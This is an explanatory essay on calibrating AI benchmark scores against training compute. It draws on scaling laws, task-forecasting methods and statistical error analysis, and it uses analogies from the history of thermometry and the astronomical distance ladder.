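# Calibrating AI capability evaluations against scaling trends in compute and performance

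## What does it mean to calibrate a measurement of AI capability?

AI capability evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it can take over a particular job, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. Most of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Evaluators give the same benchmark to many models to compare them. A benchmark might consist of a few hundred exam questions with an answer key, or of faulty computer programs for the model to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

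Suppose a new model scores 70% on a new benchmark that no other model has taken. The score may reflect a large advance. But the questions may be so easy that last year's models would also have scored 70%, or a quarter of the answer key may be wrong, in which case 70% is close to the best score a model could get by answering correctly. Evaluators cannot tell which explanation is right from the score alone. They do know that models trained with more computation tend to score higher on most tests. This loose relation gives them a rough idea of what score to expect from a given model, which they use to check results, put different tests on one scale and spot misleading scores.

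### Between a score and a capability

A capability is something a model can do, such as prove theorems or find security holes in software. Nobody observes it directly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, compares this to psychology, where researchers infer intelligence or extraversion from answers to test items. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a vocabulary for the steps involved. In their example, the instrument is a benchmark of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model solves 15 of 20 problems, so the measurement is 75%. "The system exhibits human-level math reasoning skills" is a claim, and it is much broader than the measurement.

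How far a benchmark result supports claims beyond the benchmark itself depends partly on the tasks its makers chose. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if a model does well on olympiad problems, it is reasonable to expect that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, since the techniques overlap. Inferring expert-level human reasoning is a much bigger step, they argue, because that includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems give little information about either. Even within one subject, the questions are only a sample. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two may differ.

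The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and token budget an evaluator uses to draw out a model's best performance. (Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write.) A model may do better if it can write out its reasoning before it answers, or if the evaluator collects several answers and keeps the most common one. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that the gains from these two techniques change predictably as models get more capable. A low score can therefore come from a weak model or from poor elicitation, so the best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, makes elicitation experiments a regular step in running an automated evaluation.

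Chance also affects scores. If a model answers 15 of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula for the error of a percentage gives a standard error of about 10 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%. With the same score on 500 questions, the interval extends about 4 points on either side. Guessing also raises scores, since a model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. In its report AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can also estimate how hard each question is. The method correctly estimated accuracy on the wider population of questions and quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than the simpler calculations most evaluators use.

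### Calibration in the metrologist's sense

Better statistics reduce the error around a score of 70%, but calibration is needed to establish what that score corresponds to. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines calibration as a two-step operation. The first step relates known values of a quantity, supplied by measurement standards, to the instrument's readings, with the uncertainties on both sides. The second step uses that relation to convert a reading into a result. To calibrate an unmarked thermometer, for example, one would dip it into baths of known temperature and note the height of the column in each. One could then dip it into something of unknown temperature and work out the temperature from the column's height.

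The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* draws the matching distinction between an indication and an outcome. An indication is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on a display or the marks on a questionnaire. An outcome is a claim about the thing being measured, with a unit and an uncertainty, such as "this object weighs 20 ± 1 grams." The 70% in the puzzle is an indication. Calibration also differs from adjustment, which means altering the instrument until it gives the readings it should. JCGM notes that adjustment requires calibration beforehand and usually again afterwards. The same ought to hold for benchmarks. If the makers of a test remove its faulty questions, the old relation between score and capability no longer applies to the new version.

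In machine learning, "calibration" more often refers to probability forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the events she gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. A language model can be well calibrated about its own answers and still be bad at the task, as long as it states low confidence in its many wrong answers. Calibration in this sense is a property of the model's stated confidence, whereas the metrologist's calibration is a property of the test.

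The thermometer procedure is hard to carry over to AI because no one has a model of known capability to use as a reference point, as melting ice is used for temperature. Early thermometry had a similar problem, since nobody could establish the known temperatures without a trustworthy thermometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to address it, using an example from Franklin and colleagues. Testing whether things expand when heated with a mercury thermometer seems circular, because the thermometer itself works by expansion. Checking it first against a gas thermometer that works on a different principle removes the circularity. Similarly, comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks is not enough, because they may share the same faults, so an outside reference would help.

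Psychologists mostly calibrate without a reference standard. They fit a statistical model to many people's answers to a questionnaire, and AI evaluators have borrowed this approach to build scales from many benchmarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good fit "does not yet determine what the questionnaire is measuring". The AI field makes little use of metrology, as Perrier complains. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

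### Training compute

The outside reference that evaluators most often reach for is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that went into training a model. For a standard language model one can estimate it on the back of an envelope. The model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets, and training consists of passing text through the model token by token and correcting the parameters. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count two operations per parameter for each token on the way forward, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, costs about twice as much. That makes six in all:

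C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind described in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule is approximate. For Gopher, an earlier and larger DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports 5.76 × 10²³. This error of about an eighth matters little here because training compute differs between models by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Researchers therefore plot compute on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. The error for Gopher is about 6% of that distance.

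### The loss scaling laws

The idea that compute could predict anything about a model goes back, for language models, largely to the paper by Kaplan and colleagues. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on text from the web and recorded each one's loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text the model had not seen, so lower is better. They found that loss follows a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. On two logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line. With a well-chosen model size and enough data, the fit was

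L ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

with C in petaflop-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One petaflop-day gives a loss of about 2.66, which amounts to a typical probability of 7% for the right token. Ten petaflop-days give 2.37, or about 9%. Each tenfold increase in compute thus takes 11% off the loss and each doubling only 3%. Those are small returns, but they were remarkably regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues add that the constant in the numerator depends on how one cuts text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.

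Hoffmann and colleagues revised the picture two years later. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that treats size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because people's next words are not fully predictable. The N term is the loss added by limited model size, and the D term is the loss added by limited training data. The two papers gave conflicting advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have raised both by the same factor, a little over three. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the model size and more than four times the data. Chinchilla clearly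 outperformed Gopher, including on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, where it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher.

The constants in the published formula turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours of a figure in the paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper made matters worse. Their corrected version is

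L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

It implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the original constants implied about 70. The law therefore kept its form, but with different constants. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original data well but predicts loss less accurately the further a training run's compute exceeds that of the original runs.

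The bigger problem for calibrating a benchmark is that these laws predict error on the next word, not success at a task. The corrected formula gives losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of little more than 1%, yet the two models were over seven points apart on MMLU. An evaluator could not have predicted from the formula whether the gap would be one point, seven, or twenty.

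A score cannot follow a power law indefinitely in any case, since it has a floor and a ceiling. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C))

Here a sets the amount of compute at which scores rise, and b sets how steeply they rise. If b = 2, a model that scores 50%, at the middle of the curve, would score 88% with ten times the compute and 98% with a hundred times. With a tenth of the compute it would score 12%, and with a hundredth, 2%. The same tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 38 points to a score of 50% but only 10 points to a score of 88%. Ruan and colleagues use a curve of this kind to relate compute to benchmark results, though how closely real scores follow it varies a good deal from test to test.

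### Why compute, and what is wrong with it

Compute has some of the advantages of the gas thermometer. Developers set it before anyone runs a test, so a lucky set of questions cannot change it. It covers so many orders of magnitude that even a rough estimate separates a small model from a large one. It also does not depend on the benchmark, so a mistake in an answer key can distort every model's score without affecting the compute figures. To interpret the 70% score, an evaluator can give the new test to a range of older models whose compute is known. If models with a hundredth of the compute also reach 70%, the test is easy or has a low ceiling, and the new model's result is no evidence of an advance.

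Calibrating a capability measurement against compute differs from calibrating a thermometer, because a bath of known temperature supplies the quantity the thermometer measures, while compute is an input to training. The calibration yields a statement like "this model scores as models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP usually do", which describes capability only to the extent that compute reliably produces it. There are several reasons why it may not. A token of junk adds as much to the operation count as a token of careful prose, although Besiroglu and colleagues cite evidence that better data changes even the best balance between data and model size. Algorithms also differ, and Ruan and colleagues found that model families vary widely in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The formula 6ND covers the first, longest stretch of training on raw text and omits later stages such as instruction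 tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and can change its scores considerably. Finally, developers have not published the compute figure for some of the most important models, including GPT-4, so the reference value for those models is an outsider's estimate.

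## How can a rough proportionality serve as a measuring instrument?

Early thermometer makers, like AI evaluators now, had no trustworthy reference to check their instruments against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang explains how they managed without one.

### The thermometer's circle

A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands as it warms. To mark equal degrees along the tube, its maker has to assume that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To check this by warming the mercury one degree at a time and noting how far it rises, the maker would already need a thermometer to measure each degree.

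Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). In the general form given in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, we use a law, X = f(Y), to infer an unobservable quantity X from an observable quantity Y. Testing the law would require knowing both X and Y, but the law is our only way to find X. Y is the height of the column in a thermometer and the score in an AI evaluation.

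The problem mattered in practice because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. One could mark mercury, alcohol and water thermometers 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, and divide the space between into equal parts. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26, so at most one of them could be right.

### Fixed points

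Even the 0 and the 100 on a thermometer took a long time to settle. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman graduated thermometers by his own standard. A fixed point, a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature, would give them a common standard. NYU's notes list some early proposals, including melting butter, blood heat and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Investigators could test these proposals before they had numbered thermometers by using thermoscopes, tubes of fluid that show which of two things is hotter but not by how much. If the fluid stops at a different height each time butter melts, melting butter can't serve as a fixed point.

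Water does not always boil at the same temperature. When the Royal Society set up a committee on thermometers in 1776, the best instruments gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit, according to Granados Mateo in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, had already shown by 1772 that dissolved air mattered too. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive the air out, and the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found in 1812 that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish's solution was to hang the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water, since steam stays close to 100°C even when the water below is several degrees hotter. As Chang writes, "if defensible fixed points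 do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured."

An old model whose parameters no longer change is the nearest thing to a fixed point in AI. Nobody knows its absolute capability, but evaluators can give it every new test and know they are testing the same model each time. They have to specify the prompts and token budget, just as they would specify the pressure when using boiling water to calibrate a thermometer, because changing these conditions changes the reference point.

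### Regnault's test of agreement

A thermometer's two fixed points don't determine how to mark the degrees between them. De Luc tried to solve this by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which he expected to reach 40 degrees, halfway up his 80-degree scale. A mercury thermometer read 38.6 in the mixture, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. However, his test assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and John Dalton objected that nobody had shown this. One theory of heat implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc supposed and another that they were cooler, and an experiment to decide between them would have needed a trustworthy thermometer.

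In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault began judging thermometers only by whether those of one type agreed with one another, a property he called comparability, instead of asking which thermometer was true. This test requires very little theory beyond the principle that a real quantity cannot have two values in the same place at once. Mercury thermometers failed it. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C and one made of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5°C. Regnault then compared air thermometers filled at different densities and found them comparable, since they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C. He used air from then on for high temperatures.

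The test can only reject instruments. As Chang notes, two types of thermometer could both have passed and still have disagreed with each other, or every type could have failed. Regnault found that a thermometer containing a different gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320°C.

A benchmark's makers can run much the same test by writing two sets of questions to the same specification and giving both to the same models. If a model scores 70% on one set and 55% on the other, and chance cannot explain the gap, the score depends on which questions the makers happened to write and is no use as a measure of anything wider. If the scores agree, the benchmark is consistent, though it may still measure something other than what its name suggests.

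### Correcting each standard by the next

Regnault's air thermometer contained a mercury thermometer, which he needed to find the temperature of the air in the thin tubes connecting the parts. He was therefore relying on an instrument he had discredited, but the resulting error was small because the tubes held little air and because mercury and air thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures.

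Chang calls the wider pattern epistemic iteration. Investigators start from a standard they have some reason to doubt, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Thermometry started from the sense of touch. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with what people felt, and later let thermoscopes overrule touch. For example, a bowl of lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but a thermoscope shows that the water has a single temperature.

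An example from Daniel Fahrenheit's work, which NYU's notes take from Chang, shows how the corrections can converge. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled the mixture. The vessel would not affect the reading if it started at the mixture's temperature, but that was the temperature he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating. If the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity, a starting error of 5 degrees shrinks to 0.5 after one round and 0.05 after two, so the error in the first guess hardly affects the final answer.

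The theory that explained why gases had worked so well in thermometers came last. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined an absolute temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and his work with James Joule connected it to actual gas thermometers. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that all measurement goes through this process, including tests of the sense of smell.

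### Joining loose relations where they overlap

No thermometer covers every temperature, so scales have to be joined, and a bad join can cause large errors. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank in them. He linked his scale to Fahrenheit's through the expansion of a piece of silver, whose range overlapped with mercury's at the cool end and clay's at the hot end. He concluded that his zero lay at 1077°F and that each of his degrees equalled 130 of Fahrenheit's. Silver melted at 28 on his scale, or 1077 + 28 × 130 = 4717°F, but the modern value is about 1763°F. According to NYU's notes, Chang judged that the rival methods, such as the expansion of platinum or the melting of ice, individually had no better foundation. Their main strength was that they agreed with one another, while Wedgwood's method disagreed with them.

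Astronomers join scales over a much larger range in what they call the distance ladder. They measure the nearest distances by geometry, for example from the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth circles the Sun. Some of the stars close enough to measure this way are Cepheids, pulsating stars whose period indicates their true brightness. Astronomers can then find the distance to Cepheids in other galaxies by comparing their true and apparent brightness. A few of those galaxies have also had a type Ia supernova, an exploding star of nearly standard brightness that telescopes can see much further away. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes an analysis that uses 42 supernovae in 37 galaxies with Cepheids to calibrate 277 more distant supernovae.

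Each relation in this chain is approximate. A single Cepheid gives a distance to within 3–5%, and a single supernova to within about 6%. Errors in linking one relation to the next are a greater risk, because they shift every distance that depends on that link. In the late twentieth century, two groups of astronomers still disagreed by a factor of two about how fast the universe expands, partly because they calibrated their Cepheids differently. AI evaluators who combine old and new benchmarks into one scale depend on the same kind of overlap, in their case models tested on both.

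### Reading a fitted line backwards

The simplest version of the relation for an AI test is a straight line:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + error

Here a sets the height of the line and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. The error covers everything else that moves a score, such as better data, poor elicitation or a lucky set of questions. Its typical size is the scatter, s, the standard deviation of the scores around the line.

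An evaluator who knows the score and wants the compute ignores the error and solves for the other unknown:

log₁₀(compute-equivalent) = (score − a) / b

The compute-equivalent is the amount of compute at which the line reaches the observed score. Substituting the first formula into the second gives a reading equal to the true log₁₀(compute) plus error / b. The uncertainty of the reading, in orders of magnitude, is therefore the scatter divided by the slope, s / b.

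Researchers have estimated the slope for some well-known benchmarks. Denain (2025) put it at about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. Suppose the line passes through 50% at 10²⁵ FLOP and, purely for illustration, the scatter is 6 points. A score of 62% then corresponds to 10²⁶ FLOP. The uncertainty is 6/12, or half an order of magnitude, a factor of about 3 either way. Anything from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be unsurprising, and a 95% range would run from about 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

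One such score gives only a rough estimate of compute, but it is enough to distinguish a model of 10²⁶ FLOP from one of 10²⁴. Dividing the scatter by the slope also shows why supernovae measure distance much more precisely. A supernova's apparent magnitude changes by 5 for every tenfold increase in distance, and the scatter is 0.13 magnitudes, so one supernova fixes the distance to 0.026 orders of magnitude, or 6%.

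A benchmark's value as a measuring instrument depends on its scatter as well as its slope. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, Denain found a gain of about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, but with much more noise. With a scatter of 8.5 points, the benchmark would be exactly as informative as GPQA Diamond in the example, and with more scatter it would be less informative.

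The slope also has to hold at the score in question. Below about 10²⁴ FLOP, most models in Denain's data did little better on GPQA Diamond than random guessing. The line is nearly flat there, so dividing by its slope gives a very large uncertainty, and from a score of 25% we can infer only that the model is somewhere in the flat part. The same happens near the ceiling, where the sigmoid flattens again.

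An instrument can keep giving readings outside the range in which it works. On an expedition to Siberia that began in 1733, Johann Gmelin recorded −120°F on a mercury thermometer and took it as proof of extraordinary cold, but the mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40°F.

Finally, the line is an estimate. If the true slope is 10 points per order of magnitude of compute and the evaluator uses 12, a model 24 points above the reference will appear to be 2 orders of magnitude ahead instead of 2.4. The line also shifts over time. Denain found that newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, outscored older ones trained with the same compute. A compute-equivalent therefore needs a date, because 10²⁶ FLOP implies a different level of performance by 2023 standards than by 2025 standards.

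### Why ten tests may be worth two

The obvious way to reduce the scatter is to average several tests. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. Take n tests with the same slope, each with scatter s, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s², which gives

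variance of the average = s² × [(1 − r)/n + r]

The first term shrinks as the evaluator adds tests. The second never does. With s = 6, the error of the average, in points, is:

| Number of tests | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 |

If scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, ten independent tests would determine the compute-equivalent to within a factor of about 1.4. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, ten of them would determine it only to within a factor of about 2.3, which is less precise than two independent tests. Adding ninety more correlated tests would hardly improve the estimate.

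Shared errors limit astronomers in the same way. Chen and Wang calculate that averaging 277 supernovae reduces the random error to 0.008 magnitudes. An error of 0.01 magnitudes common to all of them would be larger than that, and adding more supernovae would not reduce it. In *The Local Distance Network*, Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025) therefore weight each method according to the errors it shares with the others, and repeat the calculation with individual methods left out. When they replaced the supernovae with indicators based on whole galaxies, their estimate of the expansion rate, 73.5 kilometres per second per megaparsec, changed by less than 0.1, although its uncertainty doubled. An evaluator can likewise drop one benchmark at a time, or all the multiple-choice ones together, and see how much the result changes.

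Errors on different AI tests are likely to be correlated. A model trained on unusually good data will tend to score above the trend line on every test, and a model tested with a clumsy prompt format will tend to score below it on every test. Whether these shared deviations count as error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Good data is a source of error if she is estimating how much compute went into the model, because it makes her estimate too high. If she wants to know what the model can do, the advantage from good data is part of the answer, but the effect of the clumsy prompt is still an error. She cannot tell from the scores alone whether a shared deviation comes from the data or the prompt format.

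### How far the comparison with thermometers goes

The history of thermometry shows that people can build a useful instrument before they have a theory of what it measures. Regnault rejected mercury as a standard thermometer fluid without relying on a theory of heat, and an evaluator can likewise find that two halves of a benchmark give inconsistent results without a theory of intelligence. Fixed references (in AI, reference models), comparability and overlapping scales all carry over without much change.

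The single-value principle may not hold for AI capability. Regnault could assume that a body has one temperature, so two thermometers that disagreed could not both be right. But if one model writes better programs than another and translates worse, two tests can rank them in opposite orders and both be correct. Perrier describes the attributes that people want to measure in AI as, at best, partly overlapping or ill-defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument by Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt about poverty and the quality of PhD programmes: such concepts have too many aspects to measure on one scale without losing some of their meaning. Thermometry also eventually gained a theory that defined degrees independently of mercury or air. AI has no such agreed theory of capability, and researchers dispute whether equal steps on its scales mean equal gains.

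The other difference is that developers know about the tests. Using water's boiling point as a standard does not change it, but a developer can add practice problems that resemble a popular benchmark to the training data. The score then rises more than the model's ability on other tasks does. If such practice adds 12 points on GPQA Diamond, anyone using the fitted line would mistake the gain for a tenfold increase in compute. Averaging scores across benchmarks removes little of this error when the developer has prepared for all the popular ones, because the errors then correlate. A test that no developer has seen is a better check until developers start training for it.

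## How closely does benchmark performance follow training compute?

The GPQA Diamond example assumed, for illustration, that scores scatter 6 points around the trend line. The real scatter depends on which models one compares. Small and large models that one developer trains by the same recipe (the same data, design and training settings) differ in little besides compute, while models from different developers also differ in their recipes.

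Ruan and colleagues condensed the benchmark scores of 77 public models into a few measures of capability. Within a family, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the main measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. But the line's slope and height differed between families. Compute therefore predicted the difference between two Llama 2 models well, but predicted the difference between a Llama and a StarCoder, a family trained on program code, much less well.

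### Forecasts within one recipe

A developer can use the regularity within a recipe to forecast a large model's scores before training it. OpenAI did so for its *GPT-4* model, as it reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of short Python functions for the model to write. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute and correctly predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of the problems. The formula was a power law:

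−mean(log pass rate) ≈ α × C^−k

The left side is zero for a model that always solves every problem, and it grows as the model fails more often. The constants α and k come from the small models. OpenAI added that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse with scale, even though the average follows the curve. The result covers only one benchmark and one large model, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation because the company has not published GPT-4's training compute.

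Later work tested such forecasts publicly and on more benchmarks. Most of it used a two-step method that first predicts the model's loss and then converts the loss into a score. Predicting loss first helps because small models may score no better than chance on a hard test, which leaves no trend to extrapolate. Loss can still improve while scores stay at chance, because a model can assign more and more probability to the right answer without yet ranking it first.

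Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, developed the method for individual benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. They used the ladder to forecast the scores of two much larger OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models combined.

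They predicted the task loss, which is the model's loss on the benchmark's correct answers rather than on ordinary text. One question from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a dog running around to avoid a bath and asks what the woman with the bucket does next. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The task loss measures how improbable that ending is under the model, averaged over the ending's length. The model's answer is whichever of the four endings has the lowest loss.

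The first step takes the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its separate terms for model size and data, and fits it to the task loss of the small models. The second step is a sigmoid from loss to score:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the floor, a is the distance from floor to ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve and k sets the steepness. Bhagia and colleagues fitted it to about 1,400 snapshots of the small models, most of them taken partway through training. They used model size and data separately rather than compute, because compute (6ND) can be the same for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time.

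On four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts came within 2 points of the actual score for both target models. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. These are good results, given that the targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, which used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### How the errors add up

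An error in the loss carries over into the score, and the second curve then contributes an error of its own:

error in score ≈ slope of the curve × error in loss + error of the curve

If the benchmark score falls by 1 point for every 0.01 increase in loss near the target, a loss forecast that is 0.05 too high makes the predicted score 5 points too low, even if the sigmoid curve relating loss to score is accurate. The same loss error changes the predicted score most in the middle of the curve, where it is steepest, and least near the floor and ceiling.

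Bhagia and colleagues report the two errors separately for the 7-billion-parameter model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, their loss forecast was off by 7.0%. When they fed the model's true loss into the second curve, the predicted score was off by 7.6%. With both steps chained, it was off by 16.9%. The errors can also cancel, so an accurate final forecast does not prove that either step was accurate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions they left out of the main eight because it was noisy, the two steps were off by 11.4% and 4.3%, but the chained forecast was off by only 1.8%.

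Researchers can tell in advance which benchmarks will be hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the largest ladder model's loss varied over its last ten snapshots, when its ability could hardly have changed. Across ten benchmarks, this variation correlated strongly (0.82) with the error in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's score. Small tests also gave inconsistent results. OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, was hard to predict with most variants of the method, whereas MMLU and HellaSwag, which have at least five times as many questions as the others, were among the easiest to predict.

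Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that it is better to skip the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For models with the same number of training tokens per parameter, they related accuracy Q directly to compute:

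−log Q = A / C^α

This closely resembles OpenAI's formula, except that it takes the logarithm of the overall accuracy instead of averaging the logarithms for individual problems. It also produces an S-shaped curve. If α is 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, so the new accuracy is the square root of the old one. A model at 6% would go to 25%, then 50%, 71% and 84%. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%.

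The curve, fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of 2.0 points. The error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. On ARC-Challenge, a two-step fit matched the smaller models better than one of the direct formulas did but predicted the larger models less accurately.

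Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion. When they predicted the score from model size and data in a single step, the average error exceeded 30 points. The two experiments are too different to settle which method is better. Krajewski and colleagues forecast less than one order of magnitude ahead and held the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20 for the comparison. Bhagia and colleagues forecast about two orders of magnitude ahead, to models trained on several hundred tokens per parameter. Over that much longer range, their two-step forecasts were about as accurate as the ones that Krajewski and colleagues rejected. The direct formula may be better for short extrapolations, but nobody has shown that it stays accurate over about two orders of magnitude.

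Krajewski and colleagues report that when they trained on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, their formula still fitted eight general benchmarks, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics because C4 contains too little of either. The same compute can therefore yield very different scores depending on the training data, even when one team does all the training. The fits were also unreliable until models had passed a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. All the models had been trained only on raw text, with no instruction tuning or other later stages, so the results provide little evidence about the finished products that evaluators usually receive.

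Forecasts can at least account for elicitation. When Krajewski and colleagues allowed a model several attempts at each HumanEval problem, the pass rate also followed a power law in the number of attempts, and models trained with more compute gained more from extra attempts. A formula combining training compute and the number of attempts predicted held-out results to within about 3 points.

### Models from many developers

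An evaluator who compares different companies' models cannot hold the training recipe fixed. In Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen made an early attempt to measure how closely performance follows compute when the recipe varies. He collected results on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks, for 36 models of 11 designs that spanned five orders of magnitude in compute.

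Owen first corrected for differences in how training recipes balance model size and data. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that would have reached that loss with the best balance. He called this the model's scaled compute. For instance, a well-balanced model would have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, according to the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues. Owen then fitted a sigmoid to predict benchmark score from scaled compute.

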